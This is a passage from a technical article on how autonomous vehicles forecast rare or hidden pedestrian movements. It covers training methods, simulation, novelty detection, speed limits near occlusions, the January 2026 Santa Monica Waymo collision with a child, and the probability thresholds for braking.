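A pedestrian who turns back mid-crossing poses a different danger, because they may walk into the car's planned path behind them. If they walk at 1.4 m/s in both directions, a forecast that continued their original path is wrong by 2.8 metres one second after they turn around.

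A fall changes a person's shape as well as their speed. The tall, narrow box around the person becomes low and wide, the keypoints form an arrangement the network has rarely processed, and the detector may stop reporting a pedestrian. The person also stays in the lane longer than any forecast that assumes walking would predict.

Someone on an electric scooter stands upright with their legs almost still, so in a single image they can look like a waiting pedestrian. A scooter that leaves the pavement at 15 mph covers 2 metres in 0.3 seconds.

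### The wheelchair user who moved backwards

Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, tested software for self-driving cars with footage of a friend who pushes herself backwards in her wheelchair with her feet. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that the software failed to recognise the friend as a person and indicated that the car should proceed through the intersection, where it would have hit her. Moura cites Treviranus's own account, the October 2018 Medium essay *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter Is Not Better*.

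According to the study notes in 1Cademy's *Disability as an AI Outlier* (2023), Treviranus also tried more sophisticated models trained to recognise people in wheelchairs, and these ran over the friend "with greater confidence". The notes attribute this to an assumption that wheelchair users always move forwards.

Moura presents the test as anecdotal evidence, and neither retelling names the models or gives their confidence scores. The test doesn't show how often such errors happen or how a current robotaxi would respond. But the mechanism is plausible and explains why extra training could make matters worse. The early models didn't recognise a person, which is a perception problem. Fixing that would still have left a prediction problem, because nearly every wheelchair user in the new training data presumably moved in the direction they faced.

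For example, suppose a simple predictor starts with even odds that a wheelchair user will move forwards, then receives *n* examples of wheelchair users who all do. A standard formula gives the next one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of moving forwards, which is 90% after 8 examples and 99.9% after 998. The higher figure may be right for wheelchair users as a group, but it gives the wrong movement a higher probability for Treviranus's friend. A car could correct the mistake from her measured velocity once she was moving, but not while she waited at the kerb.

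Adding a "wheelchair user" class therefore solves only part of the problem. The AI Now Institute (2019) describes disabled people as a diverse population and warns that AI systems may miss important differences even among people with the same disability. Moura also objects to the engineering term "edge case", arguing that developers who treat disabled people as edge cases that deserve less attention during design all but guarantee that the finished system will treat them unequally.

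### Reweighting, resampling and contrastive training

Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021), in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors*, made an early comparison of training methods for rare movements. To find hard examples without labelling them by hand, they ranked examples by the error of a Kalman filter, a simple method that extends a road user's current motion. They then retrained good forecasting models of the time using several methods, including resampling, which repeats the hard examples, and reweighting, which multiplies their loss.

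The table gives the final error of the best of several forecasts. The overhead recordings are the ETH and UCY pedestrian datasets. The car-camera recordings come from nuScenes, a driving dataset that includes vehicles as well as pedestrians. The nuScenes errors are distances in the image.

| Training method | Overhead: all | Overhead: hardest 1% | Car camera: all | Car camera: hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
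| Standard | 0.32 m | 0.87 m | 7.1 | 36.2 |
| Resampling | 0.53 m | 1.22 m | 10.2 | 21.6 |
| Reweighting | 0.56 m | 0.76 m | 14.5 | 16.2 |
| Contrastive | 0.32 m | 0.71 m | 7.0 | 27.5 |

Resampling did worst on the overhead recordings, where it raised the error by 40% even on the hardest cases, probably because the network memorised the repeated examples. Reweighting lowered the error on those cases by 13% but raised the average error by 75%. With the car camera, reweighting more than halved the error on the hardest cases but doubled the average error, leaving the network almost equally inaccurate on hard and ordinary movements. A car with such a forecaster would handle a few rare encounters better but make larger errors in predicting nearly everyone else.

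Makansi and colleagues proposed contrastive training instead. A network converts each example into a list of numbers, called features, and bases its forecast on them. After standard training, hard examples had features close to those of easy examples that looked similar. For instance, a pedestrian about to follow a group around an obstacle had features close to those of people who would walk straight on, and the network forecast a straight path for all of them.

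Contrastive training adds a second loss that pulls examples of similar difficulty together and pushes others away. If *zᵢ* and *zⱼ* are the features of two hard examples, the added loss for that pair is

−log [exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ)]

The sum covers every other example in the batch, and τ is a constant, here 0.5. Suppose a hard example has a similarity (the product *zᵢ·zⱼ*) of 0.8 to another hard example and also 0.8 to an easy one. If these are the only other examples in the batch, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training reduces the similarity to the easy example to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.26. The hard examples then form small clusters, and the network can learn from what they have in common.

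Training still needs the ordinary forecasting loss alongside the contrastive loss. When the researchers used the contrastive loss alone, the model mapped all the hard examples to the same point, which destroyed the information needed to forecast them.

With both losses, the average error hardly changed on any of four test sets, while the error on the hardest 1% of cases fell by 12% to 24%. The smallest drop was for a network trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo recordings. Contrastive training is the better choice if ordinary forecasts must not get worse. But on the car-camera recordings, its error on the hardest cases was still 70% higher than with reweighting, so it didn't remove the trade-off between ordinary and hard cases.

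Makansi and colleagues also found that their method, like others, could not predict a pedestrian who suddenly stops and turns back. Some hard examples resembled no other hard example and stayed among the easy ones. The ranking measures how far a movement departs from steady motion, not how dangerous it is. A child already running straight towards the road counts as easy, because a Kalman filter predicts the child's path correctly.

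### Specialised networks

A mixture of experts divides different movements among several networks, called experts. Each expert trains mainly on one part of the data, and a router chooses which one to use for a given person. In 2024, Mercurius and colleagues applied this idea to pedestrian forecasting in a framework called AMEND and found that it improved forecasts in the long tail.

The gain depends heavily on the router. In an invented example, a general expert has an error of 0.5 metres on ordinary movements and 3 metres on rare ones, while a specialist has an error of 3 metres on ordinary movements and 1 metre on rare ones. If the router sends 60% of the rare cases and 1% of the ordinary ones to the specialist, the error on rare cases falls from 3 to 1.8 metres, and the error on ordinary cases rises by only 5%. If the rare movement occurs once in 100,000 examples, more than 99.9% of the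 cases sent to the specialist are still ordinary. The router also has to recognise a rare movement as it begins, which is much of the original prediction problem.

Makansi and colleagues tested a method loosely related to mixtures of experts, which sorts examples into groups of similar size and trains a separate classifier for each. It reduced the error on the hardest 1% of examples by about 2% on the overhead recordings and 1% on the car-camera recordings. The small gain is weak evidence against mixtures of experts, because the extra classifiers only helped shape the features and didn't make separate forecasts. But it suggests that dividing up the same few examples achieves little by itself.

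### Searching fleet recordings for hard cases

Companies with large fleets can look for more examples of rare movements. Cars record far more data than anyone can label, so software has to select what to keep. One such system, INSTINCT, is a neural network that analyses a vehicle's sensor data in real time and picks out the samples most likely to improve the driving system, according to WeAreDevelopers' announcement of a talk by one of INSTINCT's developers.

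Comparing the car's forecasts with what happened next makes it easier to find hard cases in recordings. If the car forecast that someone would stay on the pavement but they were in the road three seconds later, the recording supplies the correct answer without a human label. Searching for people detected by only one sensor can also help. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, this would have found 35% of the pedestrians, but not the 37% whom both the camera and lidar detectors missed. Forecast errors can't reveal those people either, because the software makes no forecast for someone it hasn't detected.

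Rare movements are also laborious to find. Suppose a fleet records 50 million encounters with pedestrians, including 500 of a particular rare movement. A filter that catches 80% of those 500 and wrongly selects 0.1% of the rest would return 400 useful clips among about 50,000 others. Reviewers would have to watch about 126 clips to find each useful one. Still, 400 examples are much better than ten because they are likely to cover more ages, speeds and kinds of street.

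In the first half of 2025, Waymo released a public dataset for end-to-end driving in long-tail situations, with 4,021 clips totalling about 12 hours. The clips show situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Events near that threshold are still about thirty times as common as one-in-100,000 events, so much of the dataset may be only moderately rare.

Waymo also changed the scoring for this dataset. In an unusual situation, braking and steering around the hazard may both be reasonable, so distance from the human driver's path is a poor measure. Human raters therefore judged several possible paths for the car, and software scores well if its path is close to one they rated highly. This is a fairer test of driving, but it doesn't separately test the forecast for the pedestrian. A car that slows for roadworks might score well despite predicting the wrong path for a worker who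 steps backwards into the lane.

### Simulated rare events

Simulation can produce rare events in any quantity. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues used it to speed up safety testing of self-driving cars by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Following the principle in Liu and Feng's appendix, they removed the uneventful moments from simulated traffic and trained the surrounding vehicles only on the critical ones. Those vehicles learned when to make a dangerous manoeuvre that would expose a weakness in the car under test. The study tested a self-driving car among other vehicles, so it doesn't show how much simulation improves forecasts of pedestrians.

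A simulator full of dangerous behaviour exaggerates the crash rate, so testers have to correct for this. If *p* is how often an event happens on real roads and *q* how often it happens in the simulator, the corrected crash rate over *n* encounters is

(1/n) Σ cᵢ × p/q

where *cᵢ* is 1 if encounter *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose that children dart out in one of every 100,000 real encounters and one in ten simulated ones. Each simulated crash with a darting child then counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. If 10,000 simulated encounters produce 20 such crashes, the estimated rate is one per 5 million real encounters. If children really dart out three times as often as the testers believed, the true rate is three times as high. Nobody can supply *p* for a movement that has never appeared in a recording.

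Training is less sensitive to the exact frequency of a movement, because its purpose is just to expose the network to that movement. Developers can also start from events that almost happened. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that crash prediction has to learn from what did not happen. For example, a simulator could alter a recording of a running child who stops at the kerb so that the child continues into the road, or starts running half a second earlier. The child's clothes, the parked cars and the light would still come from a real street.

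Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, generates whole scenes instead. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive environments, and produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the layout of the road or replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different action. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant in the road. They show variety, but not how much such scenes reduce errors in predicting a person who falls or turns back.

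One weakness of simulation is that scripted pedestrians only do what their designers imagined. If the script allows a pedestrian to walk, stop or run, none will fall over or roll backwards. Adversarial training, of the kind Feng and colleagues used, finds unexpected timings and combinations of the permitted actions, but it can't add new actions.

In self-play, software improves by practising against copies of itself, which is how DeepMind's programs mastered chess and Go. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies the approach to driving. The participants can develop behaviour that no one scripted, such as edging forward to claim a gap. But self-play rewards behaviour that serves a goal, and many of the rare movements that matter here, such as tripping, do not.

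The objection applies least to generative models, because they learn movements from recordings and can produce ones that no engineer listed. But they still have few examples of rare movements to learn from, so a model trained on a million clips that include only ten falls may generate falls that look convincing but have unrealistic motion. Makansi and colleagues warned in 2021 that even the most realistic simulations differed from the real world, and that networks could learn from those differences. Simulated images have improved a great deal since then, but a realistic picture of a pedestrian doesn't guarantee realistic movement.

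Developers could test the objection by keeping all real recordings of certain rare movements, such as turning back mid-crossing, out of training. They would train one forecaster with simulated examples and another without, then compare their errors on the real recordings. A separate team would have to choose the movements, so that the test could include some that the simulator's designers had never considered. If the simulated examples reduced errors on those movements, that would be good evidence against the objection. If they reduced errors only on movements the designers had listed, that would support it.

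It also matters who designs the scenarios, because someone who moves backwards in a wheelchair every day knows that movement from experience. Moura wants standards to ensure that synthetic data don't replace better data about disabled people, and wants disabled people involved in development even if they have no technical credentials. Treviranus argues in This Is HCD's *The Human Starburst* that people with lived experience of disability should help frame the problem from the start.

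### Recognising the unfamiliar

No training set will cover every movement, so a car also benefits from novelty detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data. Without it, a network has to assign every input to one of its existing categories. In Bielefeld University's *We want to know the limits of the algorithm* (2024), the computer scientist Robin Chan explains that a popular driving dataset has only 19 categories, such as roads, cars and pedestrians. Adding categories is difficult because each one requires more data and makes the task more complex.

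A common method measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. Ordinary distance isn't enough, because a combination of features can be strange even if each one is normal. The squared Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

Here *x* contains the input's features, *m* is their average over the training data, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose one feature represents the direction a person faces and another the direction they move. Both are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. Someone with values of 1 and 1 faces and moves the same way and has a D² of about 1. Someone with values of 1 and −1 has a D² of 40, although neither value is unusual by itself. Such a detector could in principle flag Treviranus's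 friend, as long as the network's features still contained both directions.

*Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, March 2026) adds this kind of detector to a crossing model. It uses the PSI dataset, in which human drivers judge what each pedestrian intends. The model receives four groups of features rather than raw video: the pedestrian's attention, such as gaze and hesitation; their position; the traffic situation; and combinations of these. A small transformer merges the groups and estimates the probability of crossing. The detector then compares the merged features with those from training.

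The researchers tested whether a large distance meant that the model's prediction was likely to be wrong. On the first version of PSI, which has 110 videos, the distance had an AUC of 0.77 for separating wrong predictions from right ones. On the second, with 204 videos, the AUC was 0.66. They also set aside the fifth of the predictions with the largest distances and measured the accuracy of the rest. It rose from 88.8% to 93.5% on the first version and from 70.8% to 75.2% on the second. (The paper's abstract gives a gain of up to 0.4 percentage points, which doesn't match these results and is probably a misprint.)

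Despite these gains, the detector still flags many correct predictions and misses many errors. Of every 1,000 predictions on the first version, about 112 were wrong. The 200 that the detector flagged included about 60 of those errors, compared with 22 in a random selection, but also 140 correct predictions. On the second version, the 200 flagged predictions included about 94 of 292 errors, compared with 58 at random. There, a car that slowed for every flagged prediction would slow for a fifth of all pedestrians and still act on about 198 wrong predictions per 1,000.

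A detector that predicts errors may not detect unusual movements, and Ashayer and colleagues did not test theirs on a set of falls, sudden turns or people in wheelchairs. Some of their examples suggest that it responds to things other than unusual movement. A pedestrian whose lower body was hidden behind parked cars had a distance of 26.8, almost the same as the 26.5 for someone walking openly across a marked crosswalk. A person who had paused near parked cars, giving conflicting signals, had a distance of 119.

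The most extreme example, which scored 2,330, was a crowded scene with 16 road users, but it also lacked the written descriptions that the model normally receives as part of the traffic situation. The missing text could explain much of the score, so the score is not evidence that the detector recognised strange behaviour. A detector that responds to missing inputs is still useful, because a car should be cautious when its software has incomplete information.

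*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes another approach, which lowers confidence in a forecaster whenever a road user's observed motion departs from the forecast. In one example, a self-driving car approaches an intersection at 47 mph while another car begins a U-turn from rest. The forecaster predicts that the other car will stay still or move slowly. With the confidence check, the self-driving car detects the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stops safely. Without the check, it detects the danger only 10 metres before the line, brakes as hard as it can and still crashes.

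The check doesn't need any examples of U-turns, so the same idea could help with a pedestrian who turns back or falls. But the software can detect the mismatch only after the movement has begun. A U-turn takes several seconds, while a child who darts from the kerb may reach the car's path in 0.7 seconds. At ten measurements a second, that gives the software about seven positions.

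## People hidden from view and how fast to pass them

The software gets even fewer position measurements of a child who runs out from behind a parked van than of one who darts from an open kerb, because the van hides the first part of the run. Engineers call this occlusion. It also hides the cues that crossing predictors use, including head direction, posture and earlier movement. The software still has to choose a speed for passing the van before anyone appears, using only context such as the width of the gap, the time of day, a nearby school or other children on the pavement.

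### Assuming that someone is there

One method places an imaginary "phantom" pedestrian at the edge of each hidden area and limits the car to a speed at which it would not hit them if they stepped out. The limit follows from the stopping-distance formula. If the parked vehicle is *y* metres to the side of the car's path and the phantom moves at speed *u*, the phantom reaches the path *y/u* seconds after coming into view. A car that holds its speed *v* gets past first if it is closer than v·y/u. It can stop in time if it is further away than its stopping distance, v·t + v²/(2a). One or the other is always true if

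v ≤ 2a(y/u − t)

The table gives this limit for the same delay (0.5 seconds) and braking (7 m/s²) as before.

| Gap between parked vehicle and car's path | Phantom walks at 1.4 m/s | Phantom runs at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 7 mph | No safe speed |
| 2 m | 29 mph | 5 mph |
| 3 m | 51 mph | 16 mph |

A child running across a 1-metre gap reaches the car's path in a third of a second, before the brakes take hold. The formula treats the car as a point, so accounting for a real car's length would lower all the limits.

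The safe speed depends heavily on what kind of hidden pedestrian the planner assumes. With a 2-metre gap, a car on a 25 mph street doesn't need to slow down for a walking adult, but it must slow to 5 mph for a running child. A planner that always assumes an adult will pass schools too fast, but always assuming a child will make the car crawl past every parked car.

Moving sideways in the lane also helps, since an extra metre of space raises the limit for the running child from 5 to 16 mph. In *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023), a simulated human driver approached a parked bus that might hide a pedestrian. Moving left also let the driver see past the bus sooner and then pass it faster.

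Set-based prediction replaces the single phantom with every position a person could reach. Markus Koschi and colleagues developed a version for pedestrians in 2018 that used traffic rules to narrow the set. For someone out of sight, the set starts as the whole hidden area and spreads outwards at an assumed top speed. At 3 m/s, it extends 6 metres beyond the hidden area after two seconds, enough to cover both lanes of a narrow street. A car that can always stop before the set reaches it won't drive into any hidden person who stays within the assumed limits.

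That guarantee holds only if people move within the assumed limits, and industry standards offer some guidance on setting them. A scooter leaving the pavement at 15 mph (about 6.7 m/s) would exceed a limit of 3 m/s, but raising the limit everywhere to allow for scooters would make the sets spread more than twice as fast.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) compares three versions of a planner on a road where a hill crest blocks the view ahead. The first ignores hidden objects. The second has a safety filter that checks each path against the positions hidden objects could reach. The third slows down in advance, so the filter doesn't have to intervene, and it stops in time when a stationary vehicle comes into view. A car could slow down in the same way before passing a parked van that may hide a pedestrian, although a stationary vehicle is a much simpler hazard than a running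 child.

Worst-case sets also include movements that almost nobody makes. Schumann, Engström and colleagues explain in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026) that a driver model based only on what is physically possible becomes overly cautious, because any car in the next lane might swerve. Their model assumes that other drivers will follow traffic norms until one of them breaks a norm. This assumption works less well for hidden children, who may not know the norms and can't be seen breaking one until they emerge.

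### Learning where people may be hidden

Instead of assuming the worst case, a car can use a learned estimate of probability. This is easiest when its sensors detected the person before they went out of sight. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) describes a driving network that keeps a hypothesis about a road user who is no longer visible. In one example, another network stopped tracking a road user once a vehicle hid them completely, and planned a path that crossed the road user's. BeyondSight kept tracking the road user and left more room. The method can help with a pedestrian who walks behind a van, but not with a passenger who gets out on the far side of a car and was never in view.

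A network has to learn where people tend to emerge if it is to anticipate those its sensors have not detected. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a driving model on pairs of scenes in which a pedestrian emerges from a hidden area in one scene but not the other. A fifth of the pedestrians are children. The expert driver the model learns to imitate slows down identically in both scenes, because they look the same until the pedestrian appears. It then stops if it needs to, or continues at the reduced speed and accelerates once it has passed the hidden area. The pairing should teach the model to slow for a hidden area but stop only for a person.

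### How much caution costs in simulation

In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) inserted hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They controlled when each came into view and when it would meet a reference car. For each encounter, software searched up to 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres for one that avoided a collision. In some encounters, it found one only if the car could have detected the hazard earlier.

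The table gives the results for 61 such pedestrian encounters. The distances are medians with the pedestrian removed, and the speeds are calculated from them.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Distance in 4 s | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to visible traffic | 100% | 40.9 m | 23 mph |
| Same planner, driving slower | 12% | 23.9 m | 13 mph |
| Same planner, with phantom hazards | 24% | 17.1 m | 10 mph |
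| PDM-Closed, which compares candidate paths | 84% | 41.1 m | 23 mph |
| LatentDriver, a learned planner | 74% | 45.6 m | 26 mph |

The 100% largely reflects how the test was designed, because the researchers selected the encounters using a reference car that drives like the first planner. More surprisingly, the phantom planner drove more slowly than the simple cautious planner and still collided twice as often, so it may have slowed too much in harmless places and too little in dangerous ones. Selective caution worked better with hidden vehicles. The phantom planner covered 49.3 metres, compared with 36.7 for the slower planner, though it collided in 16% of runs rather than 11%.

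The slower planners' collision rates were low partly because some runs never produced the intended encounter. Some pedestrians never set off, because their start depended on the car's position and speed, and some slow cars arrived too late. Ma and colleagues counted only 6% of the slower planner's runs and 10% of the phantom planner's as successful responses.

The tests also show that collisions with hidden road users can sometimes be avoided. Ma and colleagues examined 56 collisions that PDM-Closed avoided when the obstructing objects were made transparent. In 35 of them, search software found a manoeuvre that was still safe after the hazard came into view, but the software knew how everyone would move, which a real car doesn't. In *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which inserts hazards into a car's path, constant braking of up to 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision in 22% to 28% of cases when the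 look-ahead was half a second.

### The Santa Monica collision of January 2026

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car struck a 9-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings based partly on video from the car and a school camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned left onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle through its right rear door, went towards its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV.

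The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries that did not require medical transport. The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened its own investigation on 28 January. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB later described a queue. It also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given its surroundings.

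Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query in November on a separate matter.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. With constant braking of 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres, while stopping from 15 mph takes about 3.2 metres. If the car had been going 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped about 40 centimetres short of where it hit her. Whatever the constant braking rate, it would have stopped short of that point from any speed below about 15.9 mph.

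This is an illustration rather than a reconstruction, because it leaves out the girl's own movement. She came from the car's left and the impact was near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed in front of it. A car that arrived a few tenths of a second later might have missed her even without stopping. She might also have stopped when she noticed the car. If the car had driven more slowly along the whole street, it would have been somewhere else when she came out.

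### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo says that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. Waymo attributes the 14 mph estimate to its "peer-reviewed model", evidently NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). NIEON represents a driver who never gets distracted or tired, so it is a stricter standard than the average human driver (Waymo, 2022).

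NIEON needs a response time for each situation. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* that a fixed reaction time is inadequate. In studies where the car ahead braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the circumstances of each test, mainly the time gap between the cars, explained 88% of the variation. An influential scheme from 2000 had instead assigned a set time to each type of event: 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for expected events, 1.25 for unexpected ones and 1.5 for surprise intrusions.

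The framework starts from what the driver expects. Someone approaching a red light expects the car ahead to brake, so its brake lights aren't surprising and don't call for an emergency response. When evidence contradicts the driver's expectation, their belief about what will happen begins to shift. They brake or swerve once the strength of the new belief passes a threshold.

Waymo puts this into practice with a formula fitted to human responses:

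response time = c + k × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising evidence takes to build up, and *c* and *k* are constants. When a child appears suddenly, the ramp-up time is short, so the formula predicts a quick response. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that changing *c* is similar to choosing a quicker or slower part of the human population. Waymo can therefore make the standard stricter by lowering *c*.

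The 14 mph figure is plausible. With braking of 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres, which is 2.3 metres less than the Waymo car used. At 17 mph, a car covers 2.3 metres in 0.3 seconds. On these assumptions, Waymo's claim implies that its car started braking 0.3 seconds before an attentive human would have. That is close to the difference between the driverless racing car's delay and a typical human driver's.

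### Should the car have slowed earlier?

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman objects that NIEON measures only the response after the girl becomes visible, not whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, would instead compare the car with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the risks in the scene. He considers a child appearing from between cars an ordinary event at school dropoff.

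Approaching more slowly could have mattered more than reacting faster. Under the same braking assumptions, a human driving just under 12 mph could have started braking 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo car and still stopped in time. Koopman similarly notes in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records.

In the framework behind NIEON, reaction time also depends on expectation, because a driver who already suspects that a child may run out needs less evidence before braking. Suppose that each tenth of a second of evidence multiplies the odds of a child running out by ten, and that the driver brakes at 90% certainty. A driver who starts at 0.1% brakes after 0.40 seconds, and one who starts at 2% brakes after 0.26 seconds. At 17 mph, a car travels about a metre in the time between the two. These numbers are invented, but they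 show that an attentive driver near a school should both approach more slowly and react sooner.

Waymo also has a reasonable case. The car was 8 mph below the limit, and may already have been responding to its surroundings or still accelerating after the turn. Koopman acknowledges that outsiders don't know whether it adapted its speed. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, an academic who directs the Autonomous Vehicles and the City Initiative in San Francisco, points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder.

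Simulation evidence also suggests that Waymo's cars respond well once a conflict has begun. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes. Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON, and did better in every case. But these results concern how well the cars respond, which Koopman doesn't dispute.

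Waymo's researchers draw the same distinction as Koopman. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) separate avoiding a conflict through "defensive" driving from avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun, and they stress the importance of defensive driving. NIEON tests collision avoidance after a conflict has begun, so the 14 mph figure can't establish that 17 mph was a suitable speed.

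In June 2026, Waymo introduced a broader model called ReD, for Reference Driver, which it says can represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether (Waymo, 2026). In principle, this directly answers Koopman's objection. But Schumann and colleagues tested the model behind ReD on three conflicts between cars and none with pedestrians, and Waymo's announcement doesn't apply ReD to the Santa Monica crash. The earlier model of a driver passing a parked bus shows that the approach can handle hidden pedestrians, but applying it to this crash would require estimating how likely a child was to emerge from that queue.

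Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser quoted by Axios, has asked Waymo to release its video, which could show what the girl was doing before she came out. Measuring how fast careful drivers pass the same school at drop-off time would test Koopman's claim more directly. His argument about context is persuasive on the public evidence, because the car had just stopped outside the school, but that evidence doesn't yet establish how much slower than 17 mph a careful driver would have gone.

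### Why a car can't slow for every parked vehicle

Koopman's argument applies to a school at drop-off time, but a car that treated every parked vehicle the same way would be overcautious. A 500-metre street lined with parked cars takes 45 seconds to drive at 25 mph and 93 seconds at 12 mph. At 5 mph, the limit for a running child and a 2-metre gap, it takes more than three and a half minutes, and drivers behind would be tempted to overtake.

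The same amount of slowing can be wasteful on one street and sensible on another. A car that slows from 25 to 12 mph for 30 metres at each parked vehicle loses about three seconds per vehicle. Suppose someone steps out from behind one in 100,000 parked vehicles on an ordinary street, and one in 500 outside a school at drop-off time. The car would lose 83 hours for each person who stepped out on the ordinary street, but only 25 minutes outside the school. Real rates would have to come from fleet recordings, broken down by place and time of day.

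Training a car to be cautious can also slow it down where nobody is hidden. Ma and colleagues retrained LatentDriver on examples of safe responses to hidden hazards. In 484 encounters where a safe response was still possible after the hazard appeared, its collision rate was 24%, compared with 78% for a version given the same amount of training on ordinary driving alone. But with no hazard present, it covered 58 metres in eight seconds instead of 71. It also hit other road users in 4.6% of tests, up from 0.4%, although the recorded traffic could not react to it. Slower driving doesn't explain all of the improvement. In encounters where the retrained planner travelled at least as far as the comparison version when no hazard was present, collisions still fell from 77% to 42%.

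School-zone speed limits are a simple way to slow cars according to context, if the cars obey them. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, which the agency began evaluating in October, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis do not. A limit also changes abruptly at a sign, even when the risk continues past it. In Santa Monica, the limit rose from 15 to 25 mph about 12 metres before the place where the girl was hit, but the queue of cars dropping off children continued beyond the sign.

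## Turning an uncertain prediction into a decision to brake

For most people at the kerb, the planner receives a small probability that they will step out, and it must decide whether that justifies braking. It can't wait until a crossing is more likely than not, because hitting someone is much worse than stopping needlessly.

### The probability at which braking pays off

Let *p* be the probability that a pedestrian will enter the car's path, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the car brakes, it pays *F* whenever the person stays put, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it carries on, the expected cost is pM. Braking is the cheaper choice when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

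p > F/(F + M)

With F = 1 and M = 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The car should brake for someone with a 0.2% chance of stepping out, even though 499 of every 500 such stops will turn out to be needless.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 people near the kerb step out, a tenth of the rate in the earlier base-rate example. Without any cues, each person has an estimated risk of 0.2%, which is above the threshold, so the car brakes for all of them. With a predictor that catches 95% of those who step out and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the car no longer brakes for everyone.

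| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 20 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Always brake | 0 | 9,980 | 9,980 |
| Brake for people the predictor flags | 1 | about 200 | about 1,200 |

Only 19 of the 219 people flagged step out, so 91% of the braking is still needless. The predictor is useful mainly because it lets the car drive past everyone else. Among the people it doesn't flag, about one in 9,800 steps out, a risk of 0.01%. If the predictor caught only half of those who step out, with the same rate of false alarms, the risk among unflagged people would be 0.102%, just above the threshold, and the car would still have to brake for everyone.

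The choice of *M* is a judgement, and 1,000 may be too low. A needless stop that delays four people by ten seconds takes 40 seconds of their time in total. If *F* counted only that delay, a miss would count the same as 11 hours of delay, which is far too little for a serious injury. But most misses in this sense don't end in a collision, because the car can still brake after the person steps out, and the person may stop or hurry. Needless braking also has dangers. Uber's records, which the NTSB examined after the Tempe crash, list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the records don't show how often needless braking was the cause.

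If *M* were a million, the threshold would be 0.0001%. Even the people the good predictor cleared would have predicted probabilities a hundred times higher than that, so the car would brake for all 10,000. With *M* that high, no available predictor could prevent the excessive braking if the planner had to choose between full speed and a hard stop.

### Slowing by degrees

A real planner can also ease off. The penalties in this table are invented, based on the assumption that easing off prevents most but not all of the harm.

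| Response | Cost if the person stays | Cost if the person steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ease off | 0.1 | 200 |
| Brake hard | 1 | 0 |

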